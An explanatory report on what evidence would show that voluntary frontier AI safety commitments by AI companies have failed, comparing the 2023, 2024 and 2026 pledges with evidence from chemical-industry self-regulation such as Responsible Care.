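# What evidence would show that voluntary frontier AI safety commitments have failed

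## What have frontier AI companies promised, and to whom?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since 2023 the handful of companies that build these models have made public promises about how they will test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and, in some cases, hold them back. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning no law requires the companies to make or keep them. In the United States they have served as a stopgap while Congress has failed to agree on legislation.

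Companies have made some of these promises jointly, at a summit or in front of a president, and others individually, in documents called safety frameworks. The frameworks are the best place to begin because the joint promises of 2024 were largely promises to write them.

### Safety frameworks and the if-then form

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if they reach given levels of danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks most often cover the risks of AI helping with biological weapons,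 helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research.

Most frameworks rest on an if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place or hold the model back. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, gives an example and was written by someone who had helped develop the idea. Suppose a model could coach a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The primer calls such an ability a tripwire. Once a model has it, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can strip out the safeguards. A developer that cannot do both should neither release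 the model nor even store it, which in practice means pausing development when tests show the model is close to the tripwire.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on the commitment, which is part of its appeal. Those who think the ability will appear soon expect the safeguards soon, while sceptics expect the company to do little more than run some tests.

The "if" is hard to establish. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give one group of novices the model and another group only textbooks and a search engine, then count how many in each group produced the weapon. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive, and in 2024 most developers relied on much easier tests, such as written questions in biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these questions is probably far from the tripwire, but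 a good score leaves it unclear whether the model is near, and somebody has to decide. The Carnegie Endowment proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

Under OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR excerpted, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then withhold the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, which covers help with highly dangerous new threats, safeguards are also required during development. An outsider can check whether OpenAI named a level for a given model and described its safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether the help was meaningful and whether the remaining risk is small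 enough.

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve provide for later updates, so each company can change what it promised.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to President Biden's administration. Eight more firms joined in September 2023, among them Nvidia and IBM, and Apple followed in 2024. The full text is in the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023). The companies undertook to:

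- have insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways for people to tell when sound or images come from an AI
- publish a report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of each significant new model
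- give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change

These promises vary a lot in how easily anyone could tell that a company had broken them. A reader can look up whether a company published a report with a new model, whether the report covers safety tests, and whether the company has a reward scheme or a watermark. Security is harder to check. The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to limit access to staff who need it, but only insiders can see whether they do. The promise to prioritize research sets no budget or head count, so any company with a few researchers on the subject can claim to have kept it.

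The scope of the promises is also unclear. Promises about particular models apply only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" refers to July 2023, these promises cover practically every leading model since. If it refers to the time of each model's release, they don't cover a new model that is slightly weaker than the best one on the market. The wording supports either reading, and a company accused of breach could reasonably choose the second.

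None of the eight is an if-then commitment. The companies promised to test their models and report what they found, but not to withhold a model that did badly.

The administration appointed nobody to check whether the companies kept their commitments and set no penalty for breaking them. It presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies said they meant to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such regulations. The officials who received the promises left the White House in January 2025, so it is unclear who, apart from the public, could now complain if a company broke one.

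### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made the promise to hold a model back when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the South Korean and British governments hosted in May 2024. The group was much more international than the one in Washington. It included Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, alongside most of the large American developers. The official record is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By February 2025, officials had added 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, bringing the total to twenty.

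Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The company would use the framework to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

This is a collective if-then promise that leaves each company to choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so two companies can both keep it while tolerating very different amounts of danger. The frameworks that followed differ. METR notes that Cohere's and Nvidia's emphasize risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe, while xAI's sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

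Outsiders can most easily check whether a framework exists, though even that takes some interpretation. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of the documents, listed twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one and six as having published nothing. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Whether either document meets the commitment depends on how strictly one reads "safety framework". The central promise, not to build or release a model whose risks are intolerable, is harder to check because an outsider would need to know the risks of a model that the company may never have shown to anyone.

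The Seoul commitments have no inspector, and the signatories did not agree to any penalty for breaking them. In practice, groups like METR do the checking by comparing what companies publish, and they have no power to make companies disclose more.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. It is also called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", because Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. By December, reports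 named SpaceX in place of xAI, but both names refer to the same AI developer, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed earlier commitments in 2023 and at Seoul, are not among the signatories, and neither is any company from outside the United States.

Trump published the two-page text, one page of it signatures, on the social network Truth Social. It has four parts:

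1. The company sets up internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking into systems or gaining access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
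4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The design resembles the way large companies oversee their accounts. It specifies who examines the models and who hears about the results. The text is fairly precise here, because a company either has or lacks an outside auditor, and the same is true of the internal team and the board committee. The White House and the companies have since agreed on dates for these steps, the last at the end of January 2027.

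The four parts contain much less than the Seoul commitments about how much risk a company may run, with no thresholds and no promise to stop. A company must fix the problems that its own staff and auditors identify, but the four parts don't specify how serious a problem has to be or how soon the company must fix it. The companies hire the auditors, the auditors report to the board committee, and nothing in the four parts as Mascellino sets them out obliges anyone to publish the findings. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is also no date by which the auditors must finish. The public may therefore be able to confirm that every signatory has an auditor without learning what any of the auditors concluded.

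The nearest thing to a supervisor is the White House's AI task force, which agreed the dates with the companies. It is doubtful that the task force could do much to a company that missed one. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the September announcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. When asked about misuse of models, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would step in. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

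### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

The most recent text is also the vaguest. In September 2026, King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. After further confidential talks, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, published the resulting ten principles on December 4 with the announcement *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, reproduces all ten. One reads "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Others are that power over AI should not go unaccountable, that human accountability must hold where the stakes are ultimate, and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.

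The Ditchley Foundation offers its principles as values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not as a system of regulation. It has announced no arrangement for checking whether companies respect them. It is hard to think of anything a company could do that would plainly breach the principle on prudence. The principle on transparency comes closer to a standard, but it does not specify what a company must disclose or to whom.

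It is unclear whether any company has promised to follow the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that there is no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, which should know, says only that people from these companies and Amazon contributed to the text. On this evidence, the principles are a statement that several companies helped to write, and it would be a stretch to treat them as a commitment by any one company.

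### Where the law has caught up

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and lawmakers have adopted related duties in New York's RAISE Act and in the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice. The question of failure therefore concerns a mix of legal duties and voluntary promises. For example, California law may require a company to follow its safety framework, while the company's promise to the White House of an outside audit remains voluntary.

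## What would count as the failure of a voluntary commitment?

People who call a voluntary commitment a failure can mean at least six things. A company may have broken its promise (breach), or kept a promise that leaves too much risk (inadequacy). It may have done only what it would have done anyway (no added effect), or weakened the promise once it became costly (erosion). Important companies may never have joined, or may have left (incomplete coverage). Outsiders may be unable to tell whether anyone is keeping the promise (unverifiability).

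A voluntary commitment can succeed by one standard and fail by another, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose Larch, a frontier developer, promises that an outside laboratory will test every major release before launch. Over the next two years, Larch launches five models. The laboratory gets five days with each of the first four, finds nothing alarming and sends Larch a confidential report each time. Shortly before the fifth launch, with a rival about to release something better, Larch redefines "major release" to mean a model trained from scratch. The fifth model is an improved version of the fourth, so Larch launches it without the laboratory testing it. Larch had already been using the same laboratory for a year before making the promise, and two of its five competitors have promised nothing.

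### Six verdicts on one company

Larch did not breach its promise, because it tested everything the promise covered at the time. To prove a breach, a critic would need the wording of the promise, the launch dates and the dates on which Larch finished testing. Larch's own records would show no breach. If they had shown a launch before testing was complete, the remedy would be to enforce the promise, through public exposure or a penalty, rather than rewrite it.

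Whether a company has broken a commitment depends on the exact wording. The eight companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023 signed a slightly different text from the first seven. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than the company's best so far, so a company could release any number of weaker models untested without breaking those promises.

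Inadequacy is harder to prove, because the critic needs a standard from outside the promise. Five days may be too short to find a dangerous ability. A second laboratory could show this by spending a month on one of the same models and finding an ability that the first one missed. The charge would weaken if several longer examinations found nothing. Even then, someone has to decide how much remaining risk is too much. The trade publication edie reports in *The role of self-regulation* that evaluators commonly suspect such schemes of setting laxer targets than a regulator would have. The OECD warns in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) that a code may have to be watered down to win the industry's support. The remedy for an inadequate promise is a stricter one, since punishing Larch for doing what it promised would achieve nothing.

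Larch does badly on added effect, at least for the first four models, because it was already using the laboratory before it made the promise. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the promise, so the usual comparisons are with the company's earlier conduct and with similar companies that promised nothing. Larch could rebut this with internal records showing that its managers wanted to skip a test to save time and ran it only because of the promise.

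British industrial firms met their targets under the Climate Change Agreements, perhaps without doing much extra. They accepted targets for energy use or carbon emissions at about 12,000 sites, nearly all those eligible. In the first two years total emissions were well below the targets, and a government-sponsored study found widespread compliance. Firms that were going to miss their targets could buy emissions rights, so demanding targets should have led to a lot of trading at high prices, but trades were few and prices low. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, an article in the magazine Resources, concludes that the agreements achieved only modest cuts beyond business as usual. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because the agreements may themselves have prompted firms to look for cheap savings, in which case few would have needed to buy rights either.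 A more direct example comes from the food industry, where an interviewee in *A critical interrogation of the legitimacy of commercial actors* (2025) described a giant retailer that had met its targets for salt, sugar and fat before it announced them.

A promise to continue a good practice has no immediate effect, but it may still be worth having if it stops a company from dropping the practice later. Requiring every commitment to ask for something companies do not already do would rule out such promises.

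That benefit disappears if the company can rewrite the promise at will, as Larch did before its fifth launch. Dated versions of the text show erosion if the new one permits something the old one ruled out and the change came when the promise was about to become a burden. Larch's change meets both conditions. Larch could have rebutted the charge by replacing the test with an equally protective safeguard. Some revision is healthy, since tests go out of date. However, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that frontier developers revise their commitments unilaterally, so no outsider has to agree that a change is an improvement. Anyone who compares Larch's conduct only with the current version of its promise will find no violation. The remedy is to make weakening harder, for example with a notice period or outside approval, or to turn the promise into law before it becomes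 hard to keep.

To assess coverage, one lists the developers whose models could cause the harm in question and checks which of them have joined. How Larch behaves doesn't affect the result. The two competitors that promised nothing might not matter if their models were years behind. Similarly, in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) notes that the firms that stayed out of the American chemical industry's code tended to be small or to make few chemicals, and speculates that outsiders would not much mind their absence. In AI, what matters is what a company's models can do, so a developer with few staff and customers could still leave a serious gap by staying out. The remedy is to reward joining or to pass a law that binds everyone. Companies that already behave well may welcome a law. British food retailers and manufacturers have asked their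 government for stronger measures to create a level playing field, according to *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (2018).

All of this assumes that somebody knows the facts about Larch. The public would see only a line in each launch announcement saying that an outside laboratory had tested the model, and a company that had made this up could publish the same line. So Larch's promise is unverifiable, even though Larch is telling the truth. A competent investigator could establish this by trying and failing to confirm the tests from the available evidence, but a successful attempt would disprove it. *The case for mandatory reporting to enable targets* (2026) notes that food companies tend to report higher adherence than independent observers find, which suggests that a company's own word is a poor substitute for outside confirmation.

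When outsiders can't verify a commitment, the remedy is to give them access and publish what they find. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI models once they are in use, argues that pure self-regulation lacks a trusted third party to certify anything, but acknowledges that companies could create one by setting up independent auditors. Government involvement doesn't necessarily help the public. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that, as of August 2026, the White House had no plans to publish its framework for pre-release vetting of frontier models, and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

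It makes sense to address unverifiability early because it makes most of the other findings harder to reach. Without access, outsiders will struggle to establish breach, inadequacy or a lack of added effect, though they can usually judge erosion and coverage from public documents.

### One company or the whole system?

A government deciding whether to legislate needs to know whether the whole arrangement has failed, and one company's breach doesn't settle that. Some breaches will happen even in a good system, as long as it has a way to deal with them. In American advertising, for example, an industry body called the National Advertising Division can refer advertisers who ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission. Such a referral means the system is working as intended, even though an advertiser has failed to follow the code. The system fails when breaches go unnoticed or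 uncorrected, or when they become normal. Britain's payday lenders adopted standards in 2012, and the next year the government surveyed consumers to check whether lenders were following them. The survey showed that lenders did not fully comply and, according to the OECD, that the industry had failed to regulate itself effectively.

How many companies must break a voluntary commitment before it counts as a failure depends on how the harm adds up. In Canada's St. Lawrence Estuary, a voluntary agreement asks ships to slow to 10 knots in one zone to avoid killing whales. Each ship that slows down reduces the risk a little, even if others don't, so average compliance is a sensible measure. The speed limit did well by that measure. *A voluntary conservation agreement reduces the risks of lethal collisions* (2018) found compliance similar to that in American zones where the same limit is mandatory,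 although compliance was low in another zone covered by the agreement. The Canadian government led the project and paid for the monitoring.

A catastrophe caused by an AI model is different, because one release might be enough. Take six developers and suppose, purely for illustration, that five of them each run a 0.1% chance per year of releasing a model that causes a disaster, while the sixth runs a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

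1 − (0.999⁵ × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%.

If the five careful companies all halve their risk, the total falls only to about 5.2%, whereas it falls to about 3.0% if only the careless one does. In the first case, a report that five of the six companies had greatly improved would be true, but readers would learn very little from it about the danger. This reasoning applies to harms that a single developer can cause on its own. For harms that grow with use, such as biased answers, an average weighted by the number of users is more informative.

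The least careful developer may well be a member of the scheme. Lenox describes two ways this happens. Under adverse selection, firms with poor records join because membership makes them look responsible. Under moral hazard, firms that already benefit from the reputation of membership have less reason to keep spending on safety. Lenox's evidence comes from Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code. Careful firms have a reason to discipline careless ones, because outsiders blame the whole industry for an accident. After the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, other chemical companies' shares fell too. But careful firms have few ways to discipline careless ones, because antitrust law restricts collective punishment such as boycotts, and a firm facing a penalty under a voluntary code can leave.

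The OECD advises that the more serious the potential harm, the more a scheme needs high coverage and compliance. For the most severe AI risks, this suggests a strict test, under which a scheme has failed if any developer near the frontier can act recklessly without either its peers or a government finding out and stopping it. This test judges the scheme as a whole, so the scheme could fail even if the careful companies passed any test of their own conduct.

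### What were the commitments for?

Whether a voluntary commitment has failed depends on what it was meant to do, and governments and companies have given these commitments several purposes, including reducing risk directly, informing governments and the public, and developing practices that later laws can adopt. In 2024 the UK government presented the Seoul commitments mainly in terms of the first two, stressing openness about safety and the promise to hold back dangerous models. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who wrote a report on AI safety ahead of the summit, welcomed the commitments but said, as Tech Monitor reported, that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". On that view, it would not be surprising if the commitments proved inadequate by themselves.

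The 2023 commitments also served the third purpose, building practices for later law. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called them "an important bridge to government action". They have not succeeded so far as a bridge to federal law, and that would be true even if every company had kept every promise. Safety frameworks have done better, since they began as a voluntary practice and California now requires them. That counts as a success for this purpose, whether or not the frameworks have made any model safer.

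People disagree about the purpose of the Joint Commitment of September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that "this is a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. But Duball notes that President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. If Congress has still passed no law on frontier AI by 2030, those who saw the accord as a first step towards legislation would count that as a failure, while those who wanted an alternative to legislation would be pleased. The OECD lists preventing formal regulation among the benefits that industries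 seek from voluntary codes.

The purpose of a commitment also affects which kinds of failure matter. If Larch's promise was meant to inform the government, it would hardly matter that the public never saw the laboratory's confidential reports, as long as officials received them. If the promise was meant to reassure the public, keeping the reports secret would defeat its purpose. If the aim was to develop a method of testing for legislators to copy, it wouldn't matter that Larch had already been using the laboratory. Where possible, the purpose should come from what the parties stated when they made the promise, because otherwise a company and its critics can each choose the purpose that suits their case.

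### Can critics always find a failure?

Failure has so many meanings that a determined critic can find one that fits almost any commitment. This is a serious objection, because a test that every code fails cannot distinguish good codes from bad ones. Some codes do work. Gunningham and Rees (1997) argued that industry self-regulation can be effective in some settings and that regulatory theorists had dismissed it too early. Sharma, Teret and Brownell (2010), in *The food industry and self-regulation*, call self-regulation an abject failure in tobacco but more successful in forestry and marine fisheries. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) is less positive and finds the environmental benefits often questionable. The OECD's 2015 report is more favourable, but it leaves out areas where self-regulation has not worked, and nobody had independently evaluated most of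 its 23 cases.

This literature also offers general criteria for a good code. Sharma and colleagues propose eight standards that self-regulation should meet to be effective. The OECD says success depends on how strong the promises are, how much of the industry they cover, whether participants keep them and what happens to those who don't. It also recommends clear objectives, independent leadership, public monitoring and a role for outsiders such as consumer groups, and it notes that a scheme is easier to manage when the industry has few firms. The Joint Commitment covers an industry with few firms and provides for outside auditors, but it has no sanctions and no clear duty to publish. These gaps are reasons to expect trouble, but they don't show that the commitment has failed, because a code's success depends on whether it makes companies behave better.

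The best answer to the objection is to decide in advance which meanings count. There are precedents for doing this, such as the EU's law on the environmental design of products, which lists nine criteria for self-regulation, among them added value, representativeness and monitoring. For Larch and its competitors, a government could announce on the day of the promise that it will treat the scheme as a failure if any of the following happens within two years:

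- a company launches a model that the original wording covers before an outside laboratory has finished testing it
- a developer whose models are within six months of the best has not joined
- a second laboratory, re-examining one model in four, finds a severe danger that the first one missed

The list doesn't require the commitment to have changed what Larch did, so a critic who later discovers that Larch was already using the laboratory can't claim that this means the scheme has failed. Because the list refers to the original wording, Larch's fifth launch would count as a failure even if Larch redefined "major release". The parties could disagree about the exact numbers, but they would have to do so before anyone knew whom the numbers would favour.

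It is too late to set criteria in advance for the promises of 2023 and 2024. Much of the record is already known, so anyone choosing criteria now could pick the ones that produce the verdict they want. The next best option is to take the criteria from the purposes stated at the time and apply them equally to every signatory. Signatories of the Joint Commitment have until the end of January 2027 to complete the agreed steps, so a government or an independent group could still publish its criteria for that agreement before the first audit results arrive.

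## What did the chemical industry's code show when members were compared with other firms?

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code of conduct, is a useful case because researchers could compare firms that adopted it with similar firms that did not. They found no benefit for pollution but a possibly large reduction in accidents, and it took them more than a decade to reach these findings.

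### A code without inspectors

The chemical industry wrote its code, Responsible Care, to win back public trust after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the code and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 member firms made most of the industry's output.

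The code had ten principles and over 100 management practices, covering areas such as waste, worker safety, emergency planning and transport. It prescribed practices but set no performance levels. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that it required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a firm could have complied by using less office paper.

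Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association, signed by the firm's chief executive. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, there was no deadline at first, and only a consultant hired to add up the results knew how any particular firm was doing. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but by its own account it never did.

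Oversight tightened slowly. From 1994 a member could ask a visiting team to verify its management systems, and about half the members had done so by July 2000. The team checked that the firm had, for example, a plan for chemical spills during transport, but not whether the plan would work. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of lagging firms to a committee of its board. The chemical distributors' association, which had a similar code, was stricter. Nash reports that it ended the membership of nine companies that refused an on-site audit.

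### Getting the same data on members and non-members

Neither the critics' figures nor the industry's isolate the effect of the code. *Irresponsible Care*, by the American campaign group PIRG, counts at least 25,188 accidents since 1990 at the facilities of companies that belonged to the association, but it includes no firms outside the code. The American Chemistry Council says its members' workers are three times safer than those in the chemical business as a whole. Members may be safer because they are larger or make different products. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports a 24% fall since 2017 in the most serious category of process accidents, which might have happened without the code.

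Researchers got the same facts about firms that had not joined from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces the inventory to a 1986 law that responded to Bhopal, the disaster that also led to the code. Since 1987, American manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time staff have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals if they handle more than a set amount, such as 10,000 pounds used in a year. The duty is the same whether or not a plant's owner belongs to Responsible Care.

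Raw totals would still mislead, because a large plant pollutes more than a small one and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox dealt with this in four steps:

1. They took the 246 chemicals that the inventory had covered throughout and weighted each by its toxicity, using the size of spill that legally requires an emergency response. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.
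2. For each narrow branch of the industry in each year, they estimated the emissions to expect from a plant with a given number of employees.
3. They subtracted expected emissions from actual emissions. A positive result means that the plant is dirtier than others of its size and type.
4. They measured how this gap changed from year to year and compared members with non-members.

### Pollution

King and Lenox applied this method to 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. Firms that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, a pattern Lenox later described as adverse selection. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was not statistically significant in a stricter test that relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that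 the code slowed members' improvement, but they found no sign that the code sped it up.

During the same period, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Without a comparison group, observers could easily have credited the code with that improvement.

The comparison may understate the benefits of Responsible Care. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, some of the non-members' improvement was due to Responsible Care, yet it makes the program look worse in the comparison.

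A bigger difficulty is self-selection. Firms chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways that no database records. Some may have joined to get help because they found it hard to cut pollution, which would make the code look less effective than it was. Others may have already planned to cut pollution and joined to get the credit, which would make the code look more effective than it was.

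Economists try to separate the effect of membership from the reasons firms join by using an instrumental variable, something that makes firms more likely to join but affects the outcome in no other way. In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger illustrate the idea with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow then joins, all its plants become member plants, including one in Louisiana where nothing else has changed. Researchers can estimate the effect of membership by comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants whose owners had no such push to join. The method fails if the clean-up in New Jersey affects Louisiana by some other route, for instance if Dow's engineers install the same new equipment there.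 Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this problem, but such checks can't rule it out.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership in the code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so a member plant was roughly four years behind an equivalent non-member. Pollution relative to output was 15.1% higher.

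King and Lenox suggest that promising to pollute less could lead a firm to pollute more because the code worked as a "smoke screen" that made firms look alike, so dirty ones came under less outside pressure. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that the harm one chemical firm's accidents did to other firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. On that evidence, the code protected the industry's reputation, which was one of its purposes, even though it had no measurable benefit for people breathing the emissions.

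### Accidents

The same two economists found a very different result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), where they studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three, which employers must report to the federal workplace safety agency.

At first sight, members did worse, with 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other firms' plants, according to slides on Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* However, members tended to be larger firms in dirtier lines of business, so their plants may have been more dangerous to begin with. To correct for this, the economists used the share of a firm's emissions made up of hazardous air pollutants, which the law already required it to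 cut, as an instrument for membership. A firm with a high share had little extra to do under the pollution part of the code, so it was more likely to join. But equipment that captures fumes doesn't prevent falls or explosions, so the share should have had no direct effect on accidents.

With this correction, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. The exact size is doubtful because the estimate implies that, without the code, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at non-members. The estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if the code had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. There was no significant effect on fatal accidents alone. When the economists instead matched member plants with non-member plants that seemed equally likely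 to join, the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. They calculated that even this smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the code helped only in its early years, or that other firms caught up.

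Responsible Care thus looks like a failure on pollution and, at least until 2001, a probable success on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to what each goal cost firms. Preventing accidents saves a firm money on insurance and legal claims, and it depends largely on managers paying attention. The code encouraged that attention by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their peers at quarterly meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive equipment, and where no law limits a pollutant, the firm may get nothing in return. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the results, but it suggests that a voluntary code works best where firms already have a reason to do what they promised.

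The code may also have had effects that neither study measured. Nash describes research at 16 mid-sized member firms, all of which had set up audits of how safely their carriers handled chemicals. Some of these firms said the code had changed little inside their own plants beyond the paperwork.

### Did outside certification help?

An obvious explanation for these findings is that the code lacked independent checks. The association came to agree and, from 2005, required every member to have an outside body certify its management practices. Researchers could then test whether certification helped by checking whether members' performance improved more after 2005 than non-members' did. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any constant gap between the groups.

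Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. The accident result is weak evidence that certification didn't reduce accidents, because serious accidents are rare. Even the larger sample in Li and colleagues' 2014 draft had only 150 in sixteen years, so a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected.

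The lack of an effect on emissions is more telling, because plants report them every year. The effect may be missing because certifiers examined management practices, and a firm can have excellent procedures without cutting its emissions. This matters for the Joint Commitment, whose outside auditors are supposed to assess whether each company's controls work. That is a tougher test than checking whether the controls exist, but it still doesn't measure how much risk remains.

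The certification studies also had incomplete membership data. The law required plants to disclose their emissions but didn't require anyone to disclose which firms belonged to the code. Li and colleagues report that the association refused to provide its membership records despite repeated calls and emails. They had to assume that a firm listed as a member in both 2001 and 2005 had been a member in between.

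### A voluntary programme with a number to hit

The EPA's 33/50 programme, launched in 1991, had a numerical target, which Responsible Care lacked. It aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The chemicals included benzene, lead and mercury. Companies that joined could choose their own goals. They got publicity and certificates, and faced no penalty if they fell short or dropped out.

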